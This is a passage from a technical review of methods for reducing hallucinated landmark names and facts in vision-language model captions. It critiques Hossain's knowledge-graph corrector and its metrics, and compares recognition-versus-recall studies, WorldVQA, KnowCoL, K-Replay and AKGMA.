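$$\text{FVR} = \frac{\text{correctly verified claims}}{\text{entity claims} + \text{location claims} + \text{attribute claims} + \text{relationship claims}} \times 100\%$$

An entity claim is that something exists, a location claim is about where it is, an attribute claim is about its characteristics, and a relationship claim connects two entities. These categories can overlap, and Hossain gives no rule for cases where they do. For example, "Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka" makes two entity claims and one location claim, but it also connects two entities, so one person might count three claims and another four.

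It is also unclear whether a false claim counts as "correctly verified" when the program rightly rejects it. If so, this score too can rise without the caption improving. If not, a VLM that makes many false claims will lower the score however well the program checks them.

### How the three formats compared

The scores for each way of writing the graph's facts come from the two-billion-parameter Qwen model. Coherence is a human rating of fluency from 1 to 5.

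| Format | Entity accuracy | Fact verification rate | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.2 |
| Hierarchy only | 78.1% | 73.2% | 4.1 |
| Bullet points only | 65.7% | 61.8% | 4.3 |

The hierarchy did best on both accuracy scores, and Hossain finds it particularly good for spatial reasoning. It also had the lowest coherence, supposedly because it leaves the model less freedom in its wording. But the coherence ratings differ by only 0.1 from one format to the next, and Hossain doesn't say how many raters there were. Hossain also gives no rating for the original captions, so we can't tell whether correction made them less fluent.

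Entity accuracy varies by 12.4 points across the formats. This is puzzling because the program matches names to entries before it consults any format, so the format should have little effect on which names match. One explanation is that a name can also count as hallucinated when the program cannot verify the claims about it, and verification depends on the format.

If so, the amount of information in each version matters as much as its layout. In the samples in the paper's main text, the tree has four facts, the triples leave out the landmark type, and the bullet points leave out the link from Dhaka to Bangladesh. These are only illustrations, and the full versions may have contained the same facts. If they differed as the samples do, the tree may have performed best partly because it contained more information.

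Hossain also reports that using all three formats together reduced hallucinated entities by 27% compared with triples alone. The results include no row for the combination and no count behind the percentage. If the combined system left the 38 wrong names, triples alone would have left about 52 (52 × 0.73 ≈ 38), just three fewer than the uncorrected captions contained. Nearly all of the improvement would then have come from restating facts in two more formats, which is hard to believe. The 27% may come from a different set of images, or the 38 from a different configuration.

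### From 55 wrong names to 38

Hossain calls the headline measure factual improvement and defines it as the relative fall in the number of hallucinated entities:

$$\text{FI} = \frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}} \times 100\% = \frac{55 - 38}{55} \times 100\% \approx 30.9\%$$

The paper reports 31.8%, but no whole number of corrections gives that figure. Removing 17 of the 55 names gives 30.9%, and removing 18 gives 32.7%. The reported figure is less than one point from either, and the "approximately 31%" in the abstract is right.

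A larger discrepancy concerns which images the figure describes. In the abstract listed for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, Hossain attributes the same 31.8% to experiments on WikiScenes. Wu, Averbuch-Elor and colleagues built that collection in *Towers of Babel* from photos, descriptions and 3D reconstructions of dozens of landmarks, such as the cathedrals of Reims and Barcelona. *Exploiting Data Hierarchy as a New Modality for Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that it covers 99 cathedrals and that each one's images are organized as a tree, with a category for the interior and subcategories for parts such as the stained-glass windows.

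A collection of cathedrals is very different from a mixture of landmarks and everyday scenes. Two separate experiments could agree to the first decimal place, but that is unlikely. Perhaps 31.8% is left over from an earlier experiment, although the paper doesn't mention one. The counts of 55 and 38 are a better guide because readers can recalculate the percentage from them.

The paper gives no margin of error. Treating the 55 names as independent cases gives a rough 95% interval of 20% to 44% for the share the corrector fixed. The real uncertainty is larger, because a wrong city and a wrong country in the same caption often come from a single mistake. The 17 is also a net figure, so the corrector could have removed 20 wrong names and introduced three new ones.

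The accuracy of the corrected captions depends on how many names they contain in total, which Hossain doesn't report. Hossain does report that about 69% of entity mentions in the VLM's original captions were wrong or hallucinated. If that rate applies to the same 100 captions, they had about 80 names (55 wrong names divided by 0.69), of which 25 were right. If the corrector replaced 17 of the wrong names with right ones, 38 of 80 would still be wrong, or nearly half. If it deleted them instead, 38 of the remaining 63 would be wrong, or 60%.

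The assumption may not hold, because with 80 names in total, entity accuracy could only change in steps of 1.25 points, and none of the three reported values is a multiple of 1.25. No total between 75 and 85 fits all three values either. Hossain may have averaged the scores of individual captions, or may have observed the 69% on other captions. The estimate that about half the names were still wrong is therefore rough, but it is useful because the headline result describes only the change.

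### Names that count as wrong because the graph lacks them

Hossain counts a name as hallucinated if it is absent from the graph, if its best match scores below 0.85, or if the program cannot verify the claims about it. The first two criteria depend on what the graph contains, not on the photo. A correct name like "Ahsan Manzil" could therefore count as an error, and replacing it with the name of a landmark in the graph would count as an improvement.

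The paper adds that "all entities were manually annotated for reliability", which could have prevented this, since a person who knew the building would have marked the name as correct. But it does not report how many people annotated the names, how often they agreed, or whether their judgement overrode the graph. These details matter most for the 20% of images whose landmarks are missing from the graph, because the annotations would often conflict with the graph there.

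The 38 names that remained are hard to interpret for the same reason. The program had already flagged every name that was missing from the graph or scored too low, and it could have deleted them all. The 38 may be names that it flagged but left in, names that matched an entry for the wrong building, or new names that the corrector introduced. Each type needs a different fix, and the paper does not break down the 38 by type.

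### The missing comparison with deletion

Deleting every unmatched name would have been a natural baseline. It needs the graph only as a list of names, without relations or paths, and could well have left fewer than 38 wrong names. A fair comparison would also count how many correct names survive, because deleting all names, right and wrong, would have given a factual improvement of 100%. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the facts in the graph contributed anything that deletion would not.

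More refined ways of removing claims exist, and some don't use a knowledge graph at all. In a procedure described in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a language model splits a caption into short propositions, each making one claim. A VLM then gets the image and one proposition at a time, with the question of whether it is true or false. The procedure takes the probabilities of the two answers and calculates a hallucination score:

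$$h = -\log\left(\max(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}},\ \epsilon)\right)$$

If the VLM gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.05, the difference is 0.85 and $h$ is about 0.16. With 0.55 and 0.40, the difference is 0.15 and $h$ is about 1.90. When "false" is at least as likely as "true", a small positive number $\epsilon$ replaces the difference, which makes $h$ large. Propositions with $h$ below a chosen threshold count as facts, and a language model removes the rest from the caption.

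This method could delete an invented dog, which Hossain's program never checks. It could also delete "the Red Fort" from the caption of a photo of Lalbagh Fort, but only if the VLM can tell the two forts apart when asked directly. It can't supply the right name, so a graph might have an advantage there. To find out, one would have to run both methods on the same captions and count the wrong names removed, the correct names lost and the correct names added.

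### Results by group, other models and follow-up work

The paper reports only totals, not separate results for the groups of 60, 20 and 20 images, so readers cannot tell whether the corrector worked equally well on each. If the 55 wrong names were spread in proportion to the images, 33 were in captions of landmarks in the graph and 11 were in each of the other groups. To reach the total of 17 corrected names, the corrector might have fixed about 31% in every group, or 17 of the 33 (52%) and none of the other 22. In the second case, it would work fairly well for buildings that somebody had entered in advance and not at all for anything else.

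Hossain also describes the approach as both supplying the VLM with knowledge before it writes a caption and correcting the caption afterward. The experiment does not measure the effects of these two steps separately, so some of the gain may come from giving the VLM better information.

Hossain acknowledges that the set of landmark images is small and specialised, that the hand-built graph is not ready for open-ended use, and that the system was not tested on other VLMs. The paper mentions the Qwen family of models but gives detailed numbers only for the two-billion-parameter version. A larger model might make fewer mistakes to begin with, or different ones. Hossain plans to cover more images, connect the system to large knowledge sources that change over time, and evaluate more models. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or follow-up.

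The hand-built graph is probably the easiest of these limits to remove. Weyand and colleagues found their landmarks by querying Google's knowledge graph for terms such as "tourist attractions", so the landmarks already had entries in a large graph. They then followed links through Wikipedia to the photos. *ReasonVQA* (2025), a set of questions about images, connects photos from the same collection to Wikidata. It takes the landmark's name from the photo's Wikimedia address, finds the Wikidata entry with that name, and gathers facts up to three steps away. This gives the right entry as long as the photo's label is right. But a caption corrector has to start from the name the VLM wrote, and a larger graph contains more wrong buildings that the name could match.

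## Recognition tests: whether models misname the place or lack the facts

Looking up the name in a caption can correct a wrong fact only if the name is right. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, give one example with the right name and one with the wrong name. In the first, a VLM accepted that a photo showed a pale tussock moth but answered that the insect was native to the East Coast of North America. The species comes from Europe and Asia, and a lookup under its name would have corrected the answer. In the second, the photo showed Mukden Palace in Shenyang, which the VLM placed in Beijing. When asked whether this was Mukden Palace, it replied that it was the Forbidden City. A lookup under "Forbidden City" would return true facts about another palace and confirm the wrong city, as in the Red Fort example.

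The value of a knowledge graph therefore depends on how often each kind of error occurs. Hossain gives only the total for the 55 wrong names, not the number of each kind. Better measurements come from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about the thing in a photo. Two studies from 2026 found very different proportions.

### Recognising a thing and recalling facts about it

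To answer "When was this tower built?", a model has to recognise the tower and then recall the date. "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" requires only the date. If a model answers only the second question correctly, it can recall the date but did not connect it to the photo. Similarly, when a model got a question wrong, *SimpleVQA* (2025) reduced it to a question about what the image showed, and attributed a second failure to poor understanding of the image. It also tried adding the identification to the original question as a hint.

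A model can recognise a thing, know the fact and still answer wrongly. Vo and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies of the computation inside VLMs, one by Cohen and colleagues and one by Venhoff and colleagues. The language model in a VLM processes its input in a series of layers. Both groups concluded that the model works out what the photo shows only in the later layers, too late for the usual recall of facts. Venhoff and colleagues found that accuracy improved when the model wrote down the name before answering.

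This obstacle may matter less for captions. In "Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka", the name comes first, so the model already has it as text when it writes the city. But if the name is wrong, relying on that text would lead the model to recall the city of the wrong building.

### When the name is the main problem

In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs that write out their reasoning before answering: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The questions came from ViQuAE, a collection about named entities in which each question refers to its subject only through the photo. For every wrong answer to the 1,257 test questions, another language model read the reasoning and judged whether the VLM had mistaken the subject for something else. On average, 76.3% of the errors involved such a mistake. When given the subject's name instead of the photo,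 the VLMs answered 84.9% of those failed questions correctly.

Multiplying the two averages gives a rough breakdown of 100 errors. In about 65, the model misrecognised the subject but answered correctly when given the name. In about 11, it also misrecognised the subject, but answered wrongly even with the name. In the remaining 24, it recognised the subject but answered wrongly. A program that looked up the model's name for the subject would start from the right entry only in those 24 cases.

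The 76.3% is a share of errors, not of photos. Min and colleagues also asked for the name of the subject in each test image. Qwen3.5-9B got 41.6% of the names right, although it correctly answered 55.9% of the factual questions about the same images. The grading counted a name as wrong if it was less specific than the reference. Evidently a model can also sometimes answer a question without being able to name the subject, perhaps because a building's style is enough to suggest its country. A model writing a caption that names the subject has no easy question to help it.

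### What helps a model find the name

In one of Min and colleagues' examples, an aerial photo shows a university campus with brick buildings and a large white domed stadium. One line of reasoning describes these features and ends with the answer University of Northern Iowa. Another identifies the stadium as the Carrier Dome and ends with the correct answer, Syracuse University. Both mention the dome, but only the second uses it to recall the university's name. The researchers call a distinctive detail used this way an entity-recall clue.

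To test whether such clues cause better recognition, they inserted text into reasoning that had gone wrong:

1. A language model that was given the answer proposed clues for each image. The researchers discarded any clue that was not visible, gave the answer away, or was too weak for another model to name the subject from it without the image.
2. They chose questions that a VLM had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so that it had at least some of the knowledge required.
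3. They took a failed attempt, found the first wrong name in its reasoning, and inserted a clue, a general description of the image, or nothing.
4. The VLM continued from that point eight times, and a judge checked the final names.

A clue inserted just before the wrong name raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points over inserting nothing, while a general description raised it by 2.1 points. A clue inserted just after the wrong name raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while a description lowered it by 0.7. Describing a scene in more detail is therefore a poor way to correct a wrong name. However, the clues came from a model that had the answer, so the 13.3-point gain measures the effect of a good hint, not a VLM's ability to find one.

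Min and colleagues tried to train that ability with a method called ClueRL. The model answers each training question eight times. It receives a reward for correct answers and another for stating a known clue, with the second reward applied only to the words that state the clue. The subjects used for testing did not appear in the training images, so any improvement had to come from better use of knowledge the model already had.

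Average accuracy on three naming tests rose modestly, from 32.6% to 34.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 35.6% to 37.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Training that rewarded only correct answers reached 33.8% and 36.8%, so the clue reward added less than one point for either model. Accuracy on factual questions also rose, by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training included no such questions. The researchers' procedure found a clue for only 30.4% of the images in WorldVQA, one of the three naming tests.

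### When the fact is the main problem

Vo and colleagues tested four VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Many of their questions came from PopVQA, which covers popular landmarks, celebrities, logos and paintings. They sorted each model's results with a series of tests that they call an attribution tree:

1. Does the model recognise the subject? It has to answer "yes" to a question such as "Is the place in the image Mukden Palace?" and "no" to the same question with three other names from the same category. If it gets any of the four wrong, the result is "unknown entity".
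2. If it passes, does it answer the original factual question? A correct answer is a "success".
3. If it fails, does it answer correctly once the question includes the name? If so, the result is "unrecallable fact". If not, it is "unknown fact".

Another branch covers photos too poor to recognise. Vo and colleagues made these by blurring and compressing images until recognition failed, so their frequency can't be used to draw conclusions about ordinary photos. The PopVQA results below exclude them. The last column converts shares of all questions into shares of errors, using the extremes of each range, so each model's actual value lies somewhere within the range shown.

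| Outcome | Share of all questions | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 14–31% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 46–62% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 19–31% |

The best model, Gemma, answered 34.9% of the questions correctly. For all four models, the largest group of failures involved facts the model could not supply even when given the place's name. A knowledge graph lookup could help with these failures.

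### A separate remedy for each failure

Vo and colleagues also tested whether the right kind of help would raise accuracy. Small classifiers read the VLM's internal state before it began to answer and predicted which outcome was coming. GPT-5 then carried out the matching remedy, and the VLM tried again:

- For a degraded photo, GPT-5 produced a clearer version.
- For an unknown entity, it identified and briefly described the subject.
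- For an unrecallable fact, it put the VLM's own name for the subject into the question.
- For an unknown fact, it supplied one to three facts about the subject, again using the VLM's name for it.

Accuracy rose by 31 to 34 percentage points on PopVQA and by 33 to 39 on questions about plants and animals. Gemma's accuracy on PopVQA, for example, rose from 31.0% to 63.9%. For most model-dataset pairs, the largest part of the gain came from the remedy for unknown facts.

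That remedy resembles a name-based caption corrector. GPT-5 received only the question and the name the VLM had given, not the photo. Its success suggests that looking up facts by the name a model gives can work well when the model has recognised the subject. But the question specified which fact GPT-5 needed, while a corrector first has to find the false claim in a caption.

The experiment is weaker evidence for choosing a remedy based on the predicted failure. The gains are relative to giving the models no help, and the help came from GPT-5, a much stronger model than the four it assisted. A comparison with supplying both a name and some facts for every question would show how much the predictions contribute. The classifiers also had trouble distinguishing unknown facts from known facts that a model could not recall, averaging 53.5 on a measure where random guessing scored 49.8.

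### Why the two studies disagree

Misrecognition accounts for 76% of the errors in Min and colleagues' study but for no more than 31% in Vo and colleagues' results on PopVQA. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies define recognition. Accepting a name is easier than producing it, and a model that answered the four yes-or-no questions at random would still pass one time in sixteen. The alternative names are also chosen at random from the same category. For a photo of Lalbagh Fort, they might be the Eiffel Tower, a temple in Kyoto and a bridge in Prague. A model could reject all three without being able to tell Mughal forts apart, and so pass the test but still write "the Red Fort" in a caption.

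Part of this difference disappears if we count only the errors that remain once the model has the name. In Min and colleagues' study, at most 35 in 100 remain: the 11 misrecognitions that the name did not resolve and the 24 errors that followed correct recognition. In Vo and colleagues' study, at least 46 in 100 remain, which is the lowest possible share of unknown facts. The results are much closer on this measure, but missing facts are still more common in Vo and colleagues' study.

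The choice of questions could explain some of the remaining gap. PopVQA concentrates on popular subjects, which are easier to recognise. Vo and colleagues also replaced each photo with a blank white image and removed any question that at least one model could still answer. This ensures the remaining questions depend on the photo, but it also removes easily guessed facts, many of which a model would have got right when given the name. Min and colleagues used all of ViQuAE's test questions.

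The studies also used different models. Those in Vo and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025 and answered directly, while those in the other study are from 2026 and could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning first. Newer models probably know more facts, and reasoning can help to recall them, so most of the remaining errors would be in recognition. Neither study varies these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

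### From questions to captions

Both studies test question answering, so applying their results to captions is an inference. A question such as "In what country is this complex located?" requires one particular fact, but a caption does not, so a model may write "an old fort beside a lawn" without naming the place. If the model does give a name, it will tend to add facts that it associates with that name. A wrong name could therefore come with a matching city and country more often in captions than in question answering.

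Min and colleagues' definition of recognition is more relevant to captions with proper names, because the model has to produce the name itself. Their result implies that a lookup by name would often start from the wrong entry in the knowledge graph. Vo and colleagues' result may better describe small, older models like the one that produced Hossain's captions. A test on captions would need people to record, for each false statement about a landmark, whether the caption also named the wrong landmark.

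### How well the strongest models name places

The models in these experiments are far from the strongest available. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on naming alone, with 3,500 questions in nine categories. The researchers work at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, so they were also testing their own product. They left out images containing text that gave away the answer and questions that required several steps. The sample questions about places in Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* include one on the Cape of Good Hope and one on Shanhua Temple in China. An answer has to be as specific as the reference answer, so "a temple" would be wrong.

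About 15% of the questions are in the category "Locations & Architecture". The table gives F-scores, which combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The overall figures exclude questions about people, which some models refuse to answer.

| Model, February 2026 | All categories | Locations and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | 44.7 |
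| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 24.8 |

These scores understate how well the models would do on typical holiday photos. The researchers discarded every question that five leading models all answered correctly, and then some of the other easy ones. This makes the test better at separating strong models but also removes many of the landmarks that people photograph most.

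Scores were higher in July, when Kimi (2026) published results for ForceAnswer, a version of WorldVQA. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 39.1% and GPT-5.5 38.5%. Judging by its name, this version requires an answer to every question, so the scores are not strictly comparable with February's. The July table has no separate score for places.

A corrector cannot rely on a VLM's stated confidence. In the February tests, Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of its answers, although fewer than half were right. Kimi K2.5's confidence matched its accuracy best, but the average gap was still 37.9 points.

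Neither set of WorldVQA scores is broken down by region, but difficulty rose as names became rarer in a large collection of web text. This suggests that models may do worse on lesser-known heritage sites. Vo and colleagues also cite *CultureVLM* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that 16 VLMs recognised and described Western concepts well but described Asian and African ones poorly.

*PUMA* (2026) tests models on Polish material. In its geography and environment category, Claude Fable 5 scored 85 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62. These questions may involve more than naming, so the scores can't be compared with those from WorldVQA, but they show a large difference between two strong models on images from Poland.

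### Linking the photo to Wikidata

If the name in the caption is unreliable, a program can try to find the right entry from the photo itself. KnowCoL, by Zhou and colleagues (a different team from the makers of WorldVQA), does this by matching photos to Wikidata entries.

KnowCoL builds on CLIP, a pair of encoders that give an image and a matching text similar embeddings. The encoders stay fixed, and training adjusts small layers on top of them. It also learns an embedding for each of 32,122 Wikidata entities and 501 types of relation. Most of the training uses a contrastive loss, a number that falls as matching pairs become more similar than mismatched ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between photo $i$ and entity $j$, and entity $i$ is the right match, the loss for photo $i$ is

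$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

$\tau$, set to 0.07, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. Training averages this loss over many photos at a time. Suppose a photo of the London Eye has a similarity of 0.3 to the right entity and 0.1 to the only other entity. The fraction is then about 0.95 and the photo's loss about 0.06. If the two similarities were equal, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69.

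The full training loss is the sum of three parts, which have equal weight:

- The alignment loss brings the combined embedding of a photo and its question close to the embedding of the correct entity.
- The proxy loss brings each entity's embedding close to those of its description and lead images from Wikipedia.
- The knowledge graph loss fits the entities to Wikidata's triples. For (London Eye, instance of, wheel), the embedding of "London Eye" plus that of "instance of" should point in the same direction as the embedding of "wheel", and more so than when a wrong entity takes the place of either one.

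To identify the entity in a new photo, KnowCoL compares the photo and the question with each candidate's description and lead images, then returns the closest match. It doesn't look up any triples at this stage, so the graph influences the answer only through training. This comparison also lets the system recognise an entity for which it had no training photos, if the entity has a description.

Zhou and colleagues evaluated KnowCoL on OVEN, a benchmark that combines 14 image collections, including Google Landmarks v2. About half of the 15,888 test entities appear in the training photos ("seen") and the rest do not ("unseen"). They compare KnowCoL with published results for plain CLIP and for Auto-VER, which uses a generative model to write the name.

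| System | Parameters | Seen entities | Unseen entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.4 billion | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Auto-VER, larger version | 14 billion | 65.0% | 18.6% |
| KnowCoL, smallest | 0.4 billion | 34.3% | 29.1% |
| KnowCoL, largest | 2 billion | 41.8% | 36.1% |

Even the smallest version of KnowCoL beats Auto-VER by 10.5 points on unseen entities, but the largest is 23.2 points behind it on seen ones. A system like Auto-VER would be the better choice for a fixed list of famous landmarks with plenty of training photos, and KnowCoL for buildings absent from the training set.

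The graph's relations account for only part of that advantage. Removing the lead images lowered the smallest version's accuracy on unseen entities from 29.1% to 27.9%. Removing the relations "instance of", "subclass of" and "parent taxon" lowered it further, to 25.3%, still above Auto-VER's 18.6%.

The largest KnowCoL model is wrong about nearly two-thirds of unseen entities, so a corrector shouldn't automatically replace the name in a caption with KnowCoL's answer. The error rate for landmarks alone isn't reported, because OVEN also covers birds, cars and food and the scores combine them. A more cautious corrector would compare the two names. If the caption has "the Red Fort" but KnowCoL links the photo to Lalbagh Fort, the corrector could leave out both names and write "a fort", or ask a person. If the names match, that is some evidence that the name is right, but the evidence is weaker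 if both systems confuse the same similar-looking buildings.

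## Captioning experiments that supply graph facts before the text is written

A program that can link a photo to an entry in a knowledge graph can look up facts before the caption is written and give them to the captioner along with the photo. This is the main alternative to correcting the caption afterward. One clear advantage is that it doesn't need the caption to contain a name, and many captions don't. A corrector that extracts named entities has nothing to check in "a group of people standing in front of a tower", even if the tower is the Space Needle.

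### Names that a model knows but leaves out

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Generic*, found that ordinary training for captioning can make captions vaguer. They built a test set, KnowCap, of 1,424 photos showing 240 well-known subjects (89 landmarks, 71 brands, 45 film characters and 35 foods), each photo with three captions written by people who knew the subject. The main measure, recognition accuracy, is the share of generated captions that contain a valid name. OFA, one of the vision-language models they tested, scored 43.8% before further training. Training it further on COCO captions, which almost never include such names, made its captions more fluent but lowered the score to 34.0%.

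Their remedy, knowledge replay or K-Replay, uses no graph. While the model trains on COCO, it also trains on 5,000 images from its original training data, each paired with a keyword such as the name of a landmark. For each token $w$ of the keyword, the method adds up the probabilities that the model gives $w$ at every step of a caption, and then minimises a loss:

$$P(w) = \sum_t p_\theta(w \mid v, y_{<t}) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{know}} = \sum_w \left[-\log \sigma(P(w)) + (1 - P(w))^2\right]$$

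Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $P(w)$ is roughly how many times the model would write $w$. The loss for one token is 1.24 when $P(w)$ is 0.2, 0.31 when it is 1, and 4.05 when it is 3, so training favours captions that include the name about once. A second loss keeps the model close to an ordinarily trained copy, because training with the first loss alone also adds invented details to the captions.

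K-Replay raised OFA's recognition accuracy to 54.5%. For subjects that did not appear in the replay images, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 52.9%, so OFA must have already learned many of their names.

AlJunaid and Behzad (2025), in *Beam-Guided Knowledge Replay for Knowledge-Rich Image Captioning using Vision-Language Model*, extend K-Replay in a system named KRCapVLM. K-Replay has the model write practice captions for the replay images, always taking the most probable next token. KRCapVLM uses beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the best at the end. In their own run, K-Replay reached 50.4%. A learning-rate schedule raised this to 54.2% and beam search to 63.3%, but an extra attention layer lowered it to 58.9%. Where K-Replay wrote "a tower" in the Space Needle caption above, KRCapVLM wrote "the space needle".

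### How AKGMA selects its facts

Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Enhanced Image Captioning with Adaptive Graph-based Multimodal Alignment and LLM*, published in March 2026, take names and facts from a knowledge graph. Their system, AKGMA, works as follows:

1. An object detector finds things in the image. The program turns them into text queries, retrieves Wikipedia entities and links these to the graph.
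2. Starting from one entity, a small network chooses which relations to follow. It can add several entities at a time and stops when the selection reaches a set size.
3. The program writes the selected triples, such as (Alexander Stubb, position, Finnish President), into a prompt that asks for a detailed description of the image.
4. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, processes the prompt together with the image, and a trained layer converts the result into vectors for the main language model.
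5. Another program makes a scene graph of the image, with triples such as (Donald Trump, wearing, hat). AKGMA condenses it into a few vectors, four in the best version, and feeds them into every layer of the main model.
6. The main model, Vicuna-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, writes the caption.

The network in step 2 learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying different selections and favouring those that earn a higher reward. Simplified, the reward is

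$$R = \lambda R_{\text{image}} + (1-\lambda)(R_{\text{match}} + \text{CIDEr})$$

$R_{\text{image}}$ is high when Wikipedia photos associated with the chosen entities resemble the current photo and its human caption. $R_{\text{match}}$ is high when the generated caption fits its own photo better than 99 others. CIDEr measures similarity to the human caption, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. No part of the reward tests whether the caption's claims are true. Because AKGMA trains directly on CIDEr, a high CIDEr score is weaker evidence for AKGMA than for systems that don't train on it.

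In one example, a man plays the timpani, or kettledrums, from sheet music. Qwen2.5-VL described steel drums in a church, while AKGMA identified the instrument correctly. The graph connects timpani with orchestral performance and concert halls, but these facts help only after step 1 finds "timpani". The paper does not report how often step 1 finds the right entity, although recognition tests suggest that identification is often the hardest part.

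### What the graph adds

The table shows results on KnowCap from Cheng and colleagues, AlJunaid and Behzad, and Li and colleagues. GIT is another VLM that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| System | Graph | Recognition accuracy | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA, ordinary training | No | 34.0% | 78.7 |
| OFA with K-Replay | No | 54.5% | 99.6 |
| KRCapVLM with beam search | No | 63.3% | 92.6 |
| GIT with K-Replay | No | 68.0% | 78.4 |
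| Qwen2.5-VL, trained on AKGMA's data | No | 51.3% | 86.3 |
| AKGMA with Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.5% | 93.4 |

AKGMA names the subject most often, and the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL suggests that its training data is not the main reason. However, Li and colleagues leave GIT with K-Replay out of their comparison, so AKGMA's lead appears to be 27 points instead of 13.5. Their paper also probably contains a copying error, because its four text-similarity scores for Qwen2.5-VL without further training are identical to those Cheng and colleagues had reported for BLIP, an older model.

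To find out what the graph contributes, Li and colleagues varied the facts they supplied in tests on UniKnowCap, their own set of 5,873 images on subjects including medicine, technology and history. Lower CHAIR scores are better.

| Facts supplied | Recognition accuracy | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| Neighbours one step away | 54.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
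| Neighbours two steps away | 51.3% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Random walk through the graph | 57.4% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Chosen by the trained network | 77.1% | 7.3% | 4.0% |

Well-chosen facts raised recognition accuracy by 29 points but lowered each CHAIR score by only 0.8. Adding all the neighbours gave slightly worse CHAIR scores than using no graph. The paper gives no margins of error, so the order of the rows with the closest scores could be due to chance. Still, the results give reason not to put everything a graph contains about an entity into a prompt.

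The scene graph may do about as much as the knowledge graph to reduce invented objects. When the facts came from a random walk, removing the scene graph raised CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 8.0% to 8.4% and CHAIR<sub>i</sub> from 4.5% to 5.0%.

CHAIR is a poor test of this system, though, because it ignores proper names and favors vague captions. CapDec, an older captioner, named the subject in only 3.5% of its KnowCap captions, yet its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 7.7% was close to AKGMA's 6.9%. CHAIR also relies on annotated objects, but KnowCap and UniKnowCap are collections of web photos with captions, and the paper does not explain how the objects in each photo were identified.

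### Names or background facts

Removing the graph from AKGMA removes both the names and the facts about them, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. *Knowledge Completes the Vision* (You, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested names and facts separately on news photos. Its system, MERGE, also has the article that goes with each photo. It compares faces in the photo with stored pictures of named people. If there are no faces, it compares the photo with stored pictures of places and other things. It can also supply a graph of background facts about the names in the most relevant sentences of the article.

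They compared the names in the generated captions with those in the published ones. Precision is the share of generated names that are also in the published caption, and recall is the share of published names that the generated caption includes. These are the results on GoodNews, one of three collections:

| Added to the captioner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.2% | 27.6% |
| Names matched to the photo | 33.7% | 31.0% |
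| Background facts | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Both | 33.4% | 31.3% |

Supplying only background facts produced captions with more of the right names, but also more names that were not in the published caption. Supplying matched names improved both measures, and adding background facts to them changed little.

The pattern did not hold on Visual News, a collection that was not used to build the store of names and pictures. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 27.1 with nothing added, 27.3 with matched names and 28.0 with background facts. Matching probably helps most when the store covers the people and places in the photos, as a hand-built landmark graph would.

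### Disaster photos with and without a graph

*VLCE* (Rahman, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses two knowledge graphs to describe damage in satellite and drone photos: ConceptNet, which covers everyday concepts, and WordNet, a dictionary of related words. A VLM writes a first set of captions, and a smaller model trained with these captions then writes new ones. VLCE takes keywords from the training captions and looks up related terms, so "hurricane" can lead to "flooding" and "evacuation".

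This adds 1,566 words to the smaller model's vocabulary but no facts about the place in the photo. By definition, the added words do not occur in the training captions, so the model has no examples of how to use them.

The reported effect of the graphs is nevertheless large on drone photos. One version of VLCE beat the VLM's own caption on 73.6% of these images by the metric CLIPScore and on 95.3% by another metric, InfoMetIC. Without the graphs, the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%. On satellite photos, a different version did slightly better on CLIPScore without the graphs (55.3%) than with them (51.1%).

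Results close to zero suggest that the smaller model had failed. One of its captions without the graphs includes the phrase "a food area and causing harm to five people". But the two versions also use different word embeddings, ConceptNet Numberbatch with the graphs and DistilBERT without them. The embeddings could have caused the failure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the added words. Rahman and colleagues also counted the relevant objects mentioned in the captions and got 272 for the drone photos both with and without the graphs.

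Their evidence on hallucination consists of selected examples. In one, a caption made with the graphs correctly names Hurricane Michael. But all the drone photos were taken after that hurricane, so a model could learn to name it in every caption without recognising anything.

### Which scores would notice a wrong city

Most scores in these experiments measure similarity, not truth. Suppose a caption of Lalbagh Fort places it in Delhi instead of Dhaka:

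| Measure | Basis of the score | Effect of the wrong city |
|---|---|---|
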